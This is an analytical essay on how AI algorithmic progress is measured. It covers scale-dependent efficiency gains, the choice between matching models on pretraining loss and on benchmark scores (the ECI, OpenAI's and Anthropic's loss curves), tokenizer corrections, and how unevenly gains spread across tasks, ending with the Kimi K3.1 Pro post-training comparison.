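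Effective compute multiplies hardware and algorithms as separate factors. This is misleading when the algorithmic gain depends on scale, because a larger training run then raises both. A forecaster who projects the two trends separately will expect the algorithmic one to continue even if compute stops growing.

### Growth of 63% a year, or none

When an algorithm's efficiency gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer trains a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers of the same design, each with more compute than the last. The efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The gain over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, is always 2-fold, so it does not grow.

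The 63% comes from growth in compute, not from new inventions. The compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the fitted gain of Transformers over LSTMs scales with compute to the power of 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the Transformer fit. Raising 4.1 to those powers gives yearly growth in the gain of 59% to 73%.

If the scaling curves were parallel, the choice of reference algorithm would not affect the growth rate. When their slopes differ, measured progress relative to an LSTM can be fast even if the best available method does not improve. Most of the published rates, which range from three- to twentyfold a year, are given without a reference algorithm, so it is hard to know how much of each comes from the difference in slopes.

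The 0% figure depends on the doubtful assumption that mixture-of-experts saves the same share of compute at every scale. Forethought cites two scaling studies in which the saving grows with compute. The saving is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about the paper, used published experiments to derive a 3-fold saving when one part in eight is active and a 6-fold saving when one in 32 is. The commenter said that mixture-of-experts models need several times more text per active parameter than dense ones, so comparisons that give both kinds the same amount of text understate the saving. If that is right, the series would show some growth against dense Transformers too, and the share of progress that depends on scale would be above 88%.

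### An earlier attempt to sort the advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until training runs are large. They estimated each improvement's gain using the papers that introduced it. In the original Transformer paper, a model trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP translated as well as an older system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and a larger one that took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ matched a combination of older models that took 1.2 × 10²¹. They therefore put the Transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold. The improvements they classed as compute-independent had gains below 2-fold.

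They also ran experiments with nanoGPT, a compact public implementation of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained models with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They then counted how many steps each variant needed to match the unmodified model.

| Change | Their class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
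| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their classification, since the last two changes harmed the small model but did almost no harm to the larger one. This support is thin because neither change reached a gain above 1, so the experiment did not show a benefit emerging with scale. Multi-query attention exists mainly to make models cheaper to run, and sparse attention to handle very long texts. A test of training efficiency on ordinary text does not measure either benefit. The sparse attention results are also inconsistent, because in the larger model it reached a lower loss than the unmodified version (3.42 against 3.54),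 which should have produced a gain above 1.

The supposedly scale-independent changes are a bigger problem for the classification. Their combined gain should have stayed about the same at both model sizes, but it fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The test used only two sizes and a fixed number of steps, so the drop could be an accident of the set-up. The three separate gains came close to multiplying. Their product is 3.65 in the small model and 1.92 in the larger one, about 5% and 7% above the measured combined gains. How far separate gains overlap evidently depends on which changes a developer combines.

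A gain that grows with scale can still show up in small experiments. The Transformer's first published results used less compute than the larger runs in many academic studies today, and they already showed at least a 20-fold saving. Tom Davidson has argued that researchers can find such methods by extrapolating from small experiments. Josephson (2025) replied on behalf of the nanoGPT team in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that leading companies' "small" experiments now run on dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, enough to reveal gains that other researchers would miss.

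### How far can the small experiments be trusted?

The obvious weakness of the 3,360-fold figure is how far it extrapolates. The largest LSTMs in the study took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, while the figure applies to Transformers trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the essay in which Anson Ho gave his best guess of tenfold a year, calls this extrapolation heroic. It adds that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale, and that the team had little compute. The extrapolation is even longer for LSTMs, because a 3,360-fold gain implies that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match such a Transformer, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond any the team trained.

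Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, a change of only about 0.006, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. Their experiments are therefore much better evidence that the gain from Transformers grows with scale than for any particular size of that gain at the scale of 2023.

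Poorly tuned LSTMs could produce a false difference in slope, since bad settings often hurt larger models more. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each type of network. They also found that LSTMs with one layer beat those with two, and that switching off dropout, a standard safeguard against memorizing the training text, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings followed the practice of the time. For example, the LSTMs trained on sequences of 32 tokens and the Transformers on sequences of 128. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might shrink the gap or change the slope, and that they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. They point out that SGD looked much worse than other optimizers for years, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

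Two earlier studies by other teams give some support for a difference in slope. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that Transformers improve faster with size than LSTMs because they make better use of long texts, and Droppo and Elibol found a steeper curve for Transformers in speech modelling in 2021. But the difference may not apply to every network of the LSTM family. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a recent redesign, and found that xLSTM reached a lower training loss for the same compute. Gundlach's team left such variants out because they wanted a baseline from before the Transformer. That makes sense for a history of the field, but a gain measured "relative to an LSTM" also depends on which LSTM is used.

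The study also includes no experiments on data or reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues reply that loss is hard to compare between datasets, and that most of the older web datasets in one large comparison were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. They leave reinforcement learning out of scope. Epoch AI considers the omission important because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than a scale-dependent algorithm does. Gains from data could also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering training text helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Forethought expects gains from reinforcement learning to grow with scale, since a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before it can learn from its successes, but nobody has measured how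 these gains change with scale.

### Tests with larger models

The best test so far at a larger scale is *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026). It compared a standard Transformer with several modified ones in training runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, about a thousand times more compute than Gundlach's largest LSTMs used. The most successful variant starts training with fewer layers and adds copies of some of them partway through. It also rescales the signal between groups of layers and mixes in an earlier version of that signal.

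This variant's gain over the standard Transformer rose from 1.30-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.55-fold at 10²⁰. The gain from rescaling and mixing alone rose from 1.12-fold to 1.25-fold. The gain from making the standard model deeper stayed at 1.08-fold, so some design changes save the same share of compute at every scale, at least over this range.

Chen and colleagues then trained a model of the growing kind with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest run in their fits. Its loss was slightly better than the curve predicted. They estimate a 1.8-fold gain at that scale (1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP) and project a 2.7-fold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures compare the fitted curves for the two designs, and the team did not train a standard Transformer at the larger scale to check the Transformer curve. Even so, the first design's curve held at eight times the fitted compute, which is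 stronger support than the LSTM study could offer.

The effect is small compared with the Transformer's. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the gain by about 9%, whereas the gain of 2017-style Transformers over LSTMs grew by 77% by the same measure. The difference between 2017 and modern Transformers that Gundlach's team dismissed as negligible comes to about 10% per tenfold increase. The effects in the two papers are therefore about the same size, though only one paper describes its effect as a change in the exponent. Either description is adequate for comparing neighbouring model generations, but over the five orders of magnitude between a trial run and a frontier model, growth of 9–10% per tenfold increase multiplies the gain by about 1.6.

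Tuning can hide or imitate such effects. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate training recipe for each design, and when they reused the standard Transformer's recipe for one of the variants, its improvement in slope disappeared. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a similar result for newer optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters. With well-chosen rules for changing their settings as models grow, these optimizers gave a compute saving of about 1.4-fold over AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With a rule that works well for AdamW, the saving from one of them, Muon, fell below 1.1-fold at the largest size. Judging from those runs alone, an analyst would have concluded that Muon's benefit fades with scale.

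An algorithm's gain can depend on the length of training as well as the size of the model. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a modified Muon gave a 20–30% speed-up over AdamW on models with 1.2 billion parameters, and the advantage grew as training went from the Chinchilla amount of text to eight times that amount. Two runs with the same total compute can therefore have different gains if the developer divides it differently between parameters and tokens, and in such cases even a function f(C) is too simple.

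## Should models be matched on training loss or on task performance?

A compute-equivalent gain depends on how the analyst decides that two models do equally well. Analysts commonly match models either on pretraining loss or on their score on a set of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues matched models on loss in their scaling experiments, whereas most newer estimates of yearly progress use benchmark scores. The choice can change the gain a lot, even for a single pair of models.

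The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 a month later. Both came from the same base model, the network that pretraining produces. R1 went through much more reinforcement learning than V3, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, so V3 and R1 have the same loss and the loss-matched gain is exactly 1.

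Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Llama families provide a rate for converting this 6.6-point gap into compute. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter model took about ten times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model, and it scores 15.2 points higher. In the Llama 3.1 family, a tenfold increase in compute added about 8 points. R1's lead is therefore equivalent to 2.7 times the training compute at the Llama 2 rate (10^(6.6/15.2)), or 6.7 times at the Llama 3.1 rate (10^(6.6/8.0)). Neither figure includes the compute DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning or the compute R1 uses to generate its long answers.

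### How the ECI turns many benchmarks into one score

The ECI relies on item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In the version that Ho and colleagues described in 2025, each model has one number for its capability (C), and each benchmark has a difficulty (D) and a slope (a), which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The predicted score is

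score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 27% and a model at 150 should score 73%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, the two models should score 2% and 12%. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real scores.

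The models don't all have to be evaluated on the same benchmarks, as long as the sets of benchmarks overlap enough. An old model and a new one may share no benchmark, but models released between them link the two. This lets the ECI cover several years.

The units are arbitrary because the predictions stay the same if you add ten to every capability and difficulty score, or if you double all the scores and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain near 130 is not necessarily the same size of advance as a ten-point gain near 160.

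Time horizons have a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) applied item response theory to 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks, and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Lengthening a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An estimate that assumes a fixed amount of compute per tenfold increase would assign the same amount to both.

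The ECI is also a one-factor model, meaning it assumes that a single number, C, explains an AI model's results on every benchmark. If one model has a higher C than another, the formula predicts that it will score higher on every benchmark. The formula cannot represent two models with different strengths, so their ranking depends on the mix of benchmarks in the collection.

Scores also depend on the testing conditions. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, one trained to reason at length before answering and one trained to answer directly. Epoch AI scores the first at 144.8 and the second at 139.0. This gap of almost six points comes from training and running the same design in two ways, and it is nearly as large as the gap between V3 and R1. Scores are also less certain when a model has taken few tests. The 90% interval for Qwen3-Max, another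 Alibaba model, runs from 140.5 to 157.8.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, using internal benchmarks as well as external ones. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) points out that AECI scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of the public index. Internal tests are less likely to have leaked into training data, but nobody outside the company can check them.

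### Pachocki's argument for loss

Pachocki argues that pretraining loss is closer to the source of a model's ability than any benchmark. He thinks the many techniques that modern AI seems to use for separate skills mostly draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of text.

A model that predicts text can also compress it. As Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*, if a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store that token. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Average loss is the mean of the same quantity calculated with natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it into bits per token. Better compression requires better prediction, and predicting the next line of a computer program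 well requires keeping track of what the earlier lines do.

Developers design benchmarks around skills they already know to look for. Pachocki expects new models to have abilities that nobody is testing for yet, and thinks a measure based on perplexity would still reflect the underlying progress. He therefore wants developers to use it to compare themselves with each other and eventually to set shared limits.

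OpenAI measured the loss of its 13 models on held-out text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model is equivalent to a drop from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

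He doesn't say what those abilities will be, and there is no way to work them out from the series. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and also points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023. Measured by loss, OpenAI's effective compute hardly grew in those almost three years. But the two models are 27 points apart on the public ECI, which the two Llama rates convert into somewhere between 60 and 2,500 times the training compute.

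OpenAI's pretraining methods may have improved during the flat stretch, because equal loss means only that physical compute multiplied by efficiency stayed the same. Its methods became ten times as efficient if it trained GPT-5.2's base model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, but did not improve on this text if it used the same compute. The company published dates and losses but no training compute, so outsiders can't separate the two factors. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data but asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

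### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. Their fit excludes an internal OpenAI model that also appears on the chart. Other ways of fitting the trend make the later fall four to ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

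If loss follows the usual power law, loss-matched effective compute sped up by more than that, because equal drops in loss require larger percentage increases in compute as loss approaches its floor. With a floor of 0.5, for example, the increase in compute needed to lower loss by 0.01, measured in orders of magnitude, is about a third larger at a loss of 0.8 than at 0.9.

One simple explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) recalls that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems and scale up again before GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that we should prefer another explanation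 only if it is better than this one.

Anthropic's figures give this account some support. Techkoll summarizes an update that METR added when Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A recovery from company-specific trouble would produce a sharp change at one developer and a mild one at the other. But because Anthropic's loss also shows a mild change, something could still have sped up both developers, such as AI help with research.

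The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measures loss on code and that recent models train on more code, so they could improve on code without improving as much elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Measuring the same 13 models' loss on ordinary prose would largely resolve Ord's objection.

Capability scores show no such break. The public ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's models rose from 153.3 (GPT-5.2, December 2025) to 161.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026), or about 13.5 points a year. The reverse happened in 2024. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April of that year, and found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

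Three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, suggested a reason for the mismatch in a research note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll describes. They think predicting a single token and using many tokens to work through a problem are separate abilities, and that models differ in both. The benchmarks behind the ECI let models produce as much output as they need, so both abilities raise the score, while loss measures only the first. Reasoning models would then explain what happened in 2024, and better base models what happened in 2026. But the ECI stayed on a straight line in 2026, so for the idea to hold, gains from long outputs must have slowed just as gains in prediction sped up. The researchers present it as a possible explanation, and METR reviews research notes less than its reports.

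Capability trends also differ between developers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, attributes the 2024 acceleration in the ECI to OpenAI alone. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, possibly because it made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning later. Estimates of how sharply Anthropic sped up depend on where the analyst puts the break. In Anthropic's own calculations, reported in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, AECI growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is one model later, at Opus 4.6.

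### Kaplan's counterexamples

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 work on scaling laws, answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the article that accompanied Anthropic's curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches them to write code and solve science problems.

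He illustrates this with several models whose losses and abilities don't correspond. The losses and AECI scores in the table come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, and the public scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 (fixed) |
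| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | As above | 133 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | As above | 140 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |

"Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The public scores are within two points of Anthropic's for every model in the table, so the argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks. The difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 is too small to be sure of, but the difference between 3.6 and 3.7 is well outside the margin of error.

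Ranking models by loss is most awkward for GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 predicts code better, but o3 scores about ten points higher on the public index. Matching on loss therefore gives o3 less effective compute than GPT-4.5, while matching on tasks with the Llama rates gives it 4 to 15 times as much.

But the same table also contains some evidence for Pachocki's view. OpenAI trained neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 with the reinforcement learning it used to produce its reasoning models. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4, and GPT-4.5, released three months later with a lower loss, scores 137.6. Of these two models with similar post-training, the one with lower loss does better, as Pachocki would expect. Kaplan's examples are strongest as evidence against using loss to rank finished models. They don't show whether pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can later achieve.

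Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much of the progress in open-weight models is not reflected in their loss. In November 2026, he calculated the base-model loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released over 18 months and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted an equation that predicts the ECI score from loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress happened at constant loss, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

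The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, but it assumes that a year of other progress adds the same number of points at every level of loss. Every model in the sample already had reasoning training, so the sample leaves out the initial jump from GPT-4o to o1 that Kaplan's examples illustrate. At OpenAI, the share of progress at constant loss must have been well above half between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Ivanov is unsure whether his figure applies to the leading closed models.

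Loss-matching is better for comparing pretraining methods because it excludes the effects of later training. Measuring what a finished model can do requires task-matching. A figure for effective compute should therefore come with both the matching measure and the reference algorithm.

### Why two developers' losses cannot be compared

Loss is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 250 on the same text. If the first divides the text into 250 tokens and the second into 350, their average losses are 1.00 and 0.71. The second looks much better, even though both predict the text equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a comparison that ignored this would put Anthropic closer to any fixed limit.

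Bits per byte solves this part of the problem. The formula is

bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Both models in the example get 0.36, since the number of tokens cancels out. The correction may matter even within OpenAI's series. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not be corrected for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually needs fewer tokens for a given text, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the series would understate the improvement since GPT-4, which would explain some of the flat stretch.

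Bits per byte can't correct for differences in the text. Each company measures loss on its own private code, and one codebase may be more repetitive than another. oaoage reports that the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable but their levels are not. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, because a more predictable text has a different minimum loss, and the same improvement in a model will lower the loss on it by a different amount.

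A common set of held-out text would remove this obstacle, if developers agreed to run their base models on it. The text would have to be new, since published text soon ends up in training data. Ivanov ran this kind of test on open-weight models, using only text written after every model's training data ended and adjusting for tokenizers. His main result hardly changed whether he used web pages, code or a miscellaneous mixture, which weakens Ord's objection to code. Results on individual datasets agreed less well than results on the mixtures, so a common test would need text from several sources.

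Even a perfectly standardized loss can be a misleading measure of ability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur there.

### Converting loss and ECI scores back into compute

To turn two losses into a compute-equivalent gain, an analyst needs the scaling curve of the reference algorithm on exactly the text that produced the losses. If that curve has a floor E and an exponent α, the old method would need to raise its compute by a factor of

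f = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

to go from a loss of L₁ to a loss of L₂. Take the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to the 0.76 of the mathematics model, and assume an exponent of 0.1. If the floor for OpenAI's code is zero, the fall is worth a factor of about 6. A floor of 0.4 makes it 29, and a floor of 0.6 makes it about 600. OpenAI could estimate the floor and the exponent from small training runs, but outsiders have only the losses, so they can't yet convert the series into effective compute.

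Converting ECI scores into compute requires a reliable rate of points per tenfold increase in compute, which is not yet available from models that share a pretraining recipe, post-training and test settings. The Llama families come close, but their rates vary a great deal. Within Llama 3.1, going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters added only 3.5 points, or 4.6 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the 13.9 points between GPT-4o and o1 correspond to a task-matched gain of about 1,000 times, compared with 54 times at the average Llama 3.1 rate and 8 times at the Llama 2 rate. The largest Llama 3.1 model scores 129 and the best models of mid-2026 score above 160, so a conversion for current models has to extrapolate by more than 30 points.

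## Are efficiency gains even across different kinds of task?

Even with a better conversion from scores to compute, a method might not save the same share of compute on every task. A developer can check this by training models with and without the method and calculating the compute-equivalent gain for each task. If the gains on mathematics, translation and factual questions are 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8, a multiplier of 4 describes the method well. If they are 16, 4 and 1, the geometric mean is still 4, but it is accurate only for translation.

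Outsiders can't run this test on frontier models because they can't retrain those models without the method. The available evidence is less direct and consists of trends on individual benchmarks, falling prices, and comparisons between successive versions of a model.

### How the weights decide the average

Suppose a new training method improves mathematics as much as ten times the compute would, a gain of 10, but doesn't help with recalling facts, a gain of 1. Because gains multiply, the natural average is geometric. If mathematics has weight w and recall has weight 1−w, the average gain is 10^w × 1^(1−w) = 10^w.

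| Weight on mathematics | Average gain from one such method | Average gain from three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 32 |
| 90% | 7.9 | 500 |

Every row describes the same models, but weights the tasks differently. After three such methods, the gain is a factor of 1,000 on mathematics and still 1 on recall, so the average can be almost anything in between, depending on the weights. More measurements wouldn't show which weight is correct, because people who use models for different tasks could reasonably choose different weights.

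### Reasoning has improved faster than factual recall

The example is close to a measured case. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A model with ten times the parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning benchmarks, ability per parameter has doubled about every 3.5 months. If factual recall had improved at the same rate, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

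Per parameter, reasoning improved about 11-fold a year. The estimate for recall is 1.3-fold a year, but the data are also consistent with no improvement. The paper's explanation is that newer models use their parameters more efficiently for language and procedures, but not for storing facts.

These gains are measured per parameter, not per unit of training compute. Training a model of a given size on more text takes more compute, so if developers trained the newer models on more text per parameter, recall per unit of compute fell.

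Recall is also uneven across topics. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 38 models' recall of scholarly references and found that accuracy depended on both the model's size and how often the topic appeared in training data. Larger models mainly improved on less-cited topics, because recall of the most-cited ones was already near its ceiling. The same increase in size can therefore produce a large measured gain or almost none, depending on which facts are in the test.

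But factual recall may still improve. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models such as GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its tests. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly, but only 11–12% when they could think first. A method that helped models retrieve more of what they store could produce a large gain on factual questions, even if they stored no more facts.

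Prices also suggest that gains are uneven. *The Price of Progress* cites a finding that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024, though both are mathematics tests. Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks and found yearly falls ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold. These figures aren't compute-equivalent gains, because prices also reflect cheaper chips and profit margins. The rate of decline also depends on how high the target score is, so differences between tasks don't explain the whole range.

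### Did everything speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months of results.

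Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact size of the speed-up is uncertain. The cause is also uncertain, because developers expanded reinforcement learning and began using more compute on each answer in the same few months.

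WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line fit its results best. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, reinforcement learning would be a clear case of a method that helps a lot on some tasks and little on others. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the fit could easily miss a real change of pace.

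The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. It would like to add benchmarks from other fields, but few cover a long enough series of models.

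This warning weakens a common cross-check between METR's time horizons and the ECI. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, estimates that time horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold before. The author worries that the result reflects METR's choice of coding tasks, but is reassured because growth in the ECI sped up at about the same time. If the ECI also depends heavily on code and mathematics, though, their agreement is weak evidence about progress in legal advice or fiction. A rate of software progress calculated from either measure could be far too high for those tasks.

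Analysts can also wrongly attribute a difference between indexes to their mix of benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos seemed to be on trend on the public ECI but far ahead of trend on the company's AECI. He guessed that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks. A reader replied that the public figure was an outside conversion of Anthropic's own scores. If so, we can't use the contrast to infer how the two sets of benchmarks differ.

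### More training on the same base: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, allows a closer comparison. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company describes the model as its July model, Kimi K3, with substantially more post-training, and claims "consistent gains in every domain." The independent tester Artificial Analysis measured both models, and Franzen (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

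| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |

All the scores rose, but by very different amounts. Percentage points aren't comparable between tests, but the ECI formula accounts for this by giving each benchmark its own slope. In the formula, a gain in capability raises the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), by the gain times the slope. The log-odds rose by 2.6 on Terminal-Bench and by 0.11 on CritPt. For a single gain in capability to explain both, Terminal-Bench's slope would have to be about 24 times as steep as CritPt's.

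The overall score again depends on how the tests are weighted. Kimi's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 44 to 55. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the index combines ten evaluations, including every test in the table except CyberGym. If the ten counted equally, Terminal-Bench would account for about half of the 11-point rise. An index of only the last three tests in the table would have risen by three points.

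Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench (73% to 70%) and on a test of reading documents (31% to 26%), but lower on Humanity's Last Exam (52% to 61%) and CritPt (25% to 32%). No choice of slopes can explain these results, because a one-factor model has to put the same system ahead on all four tests.

### Removing one skill

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during post-training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

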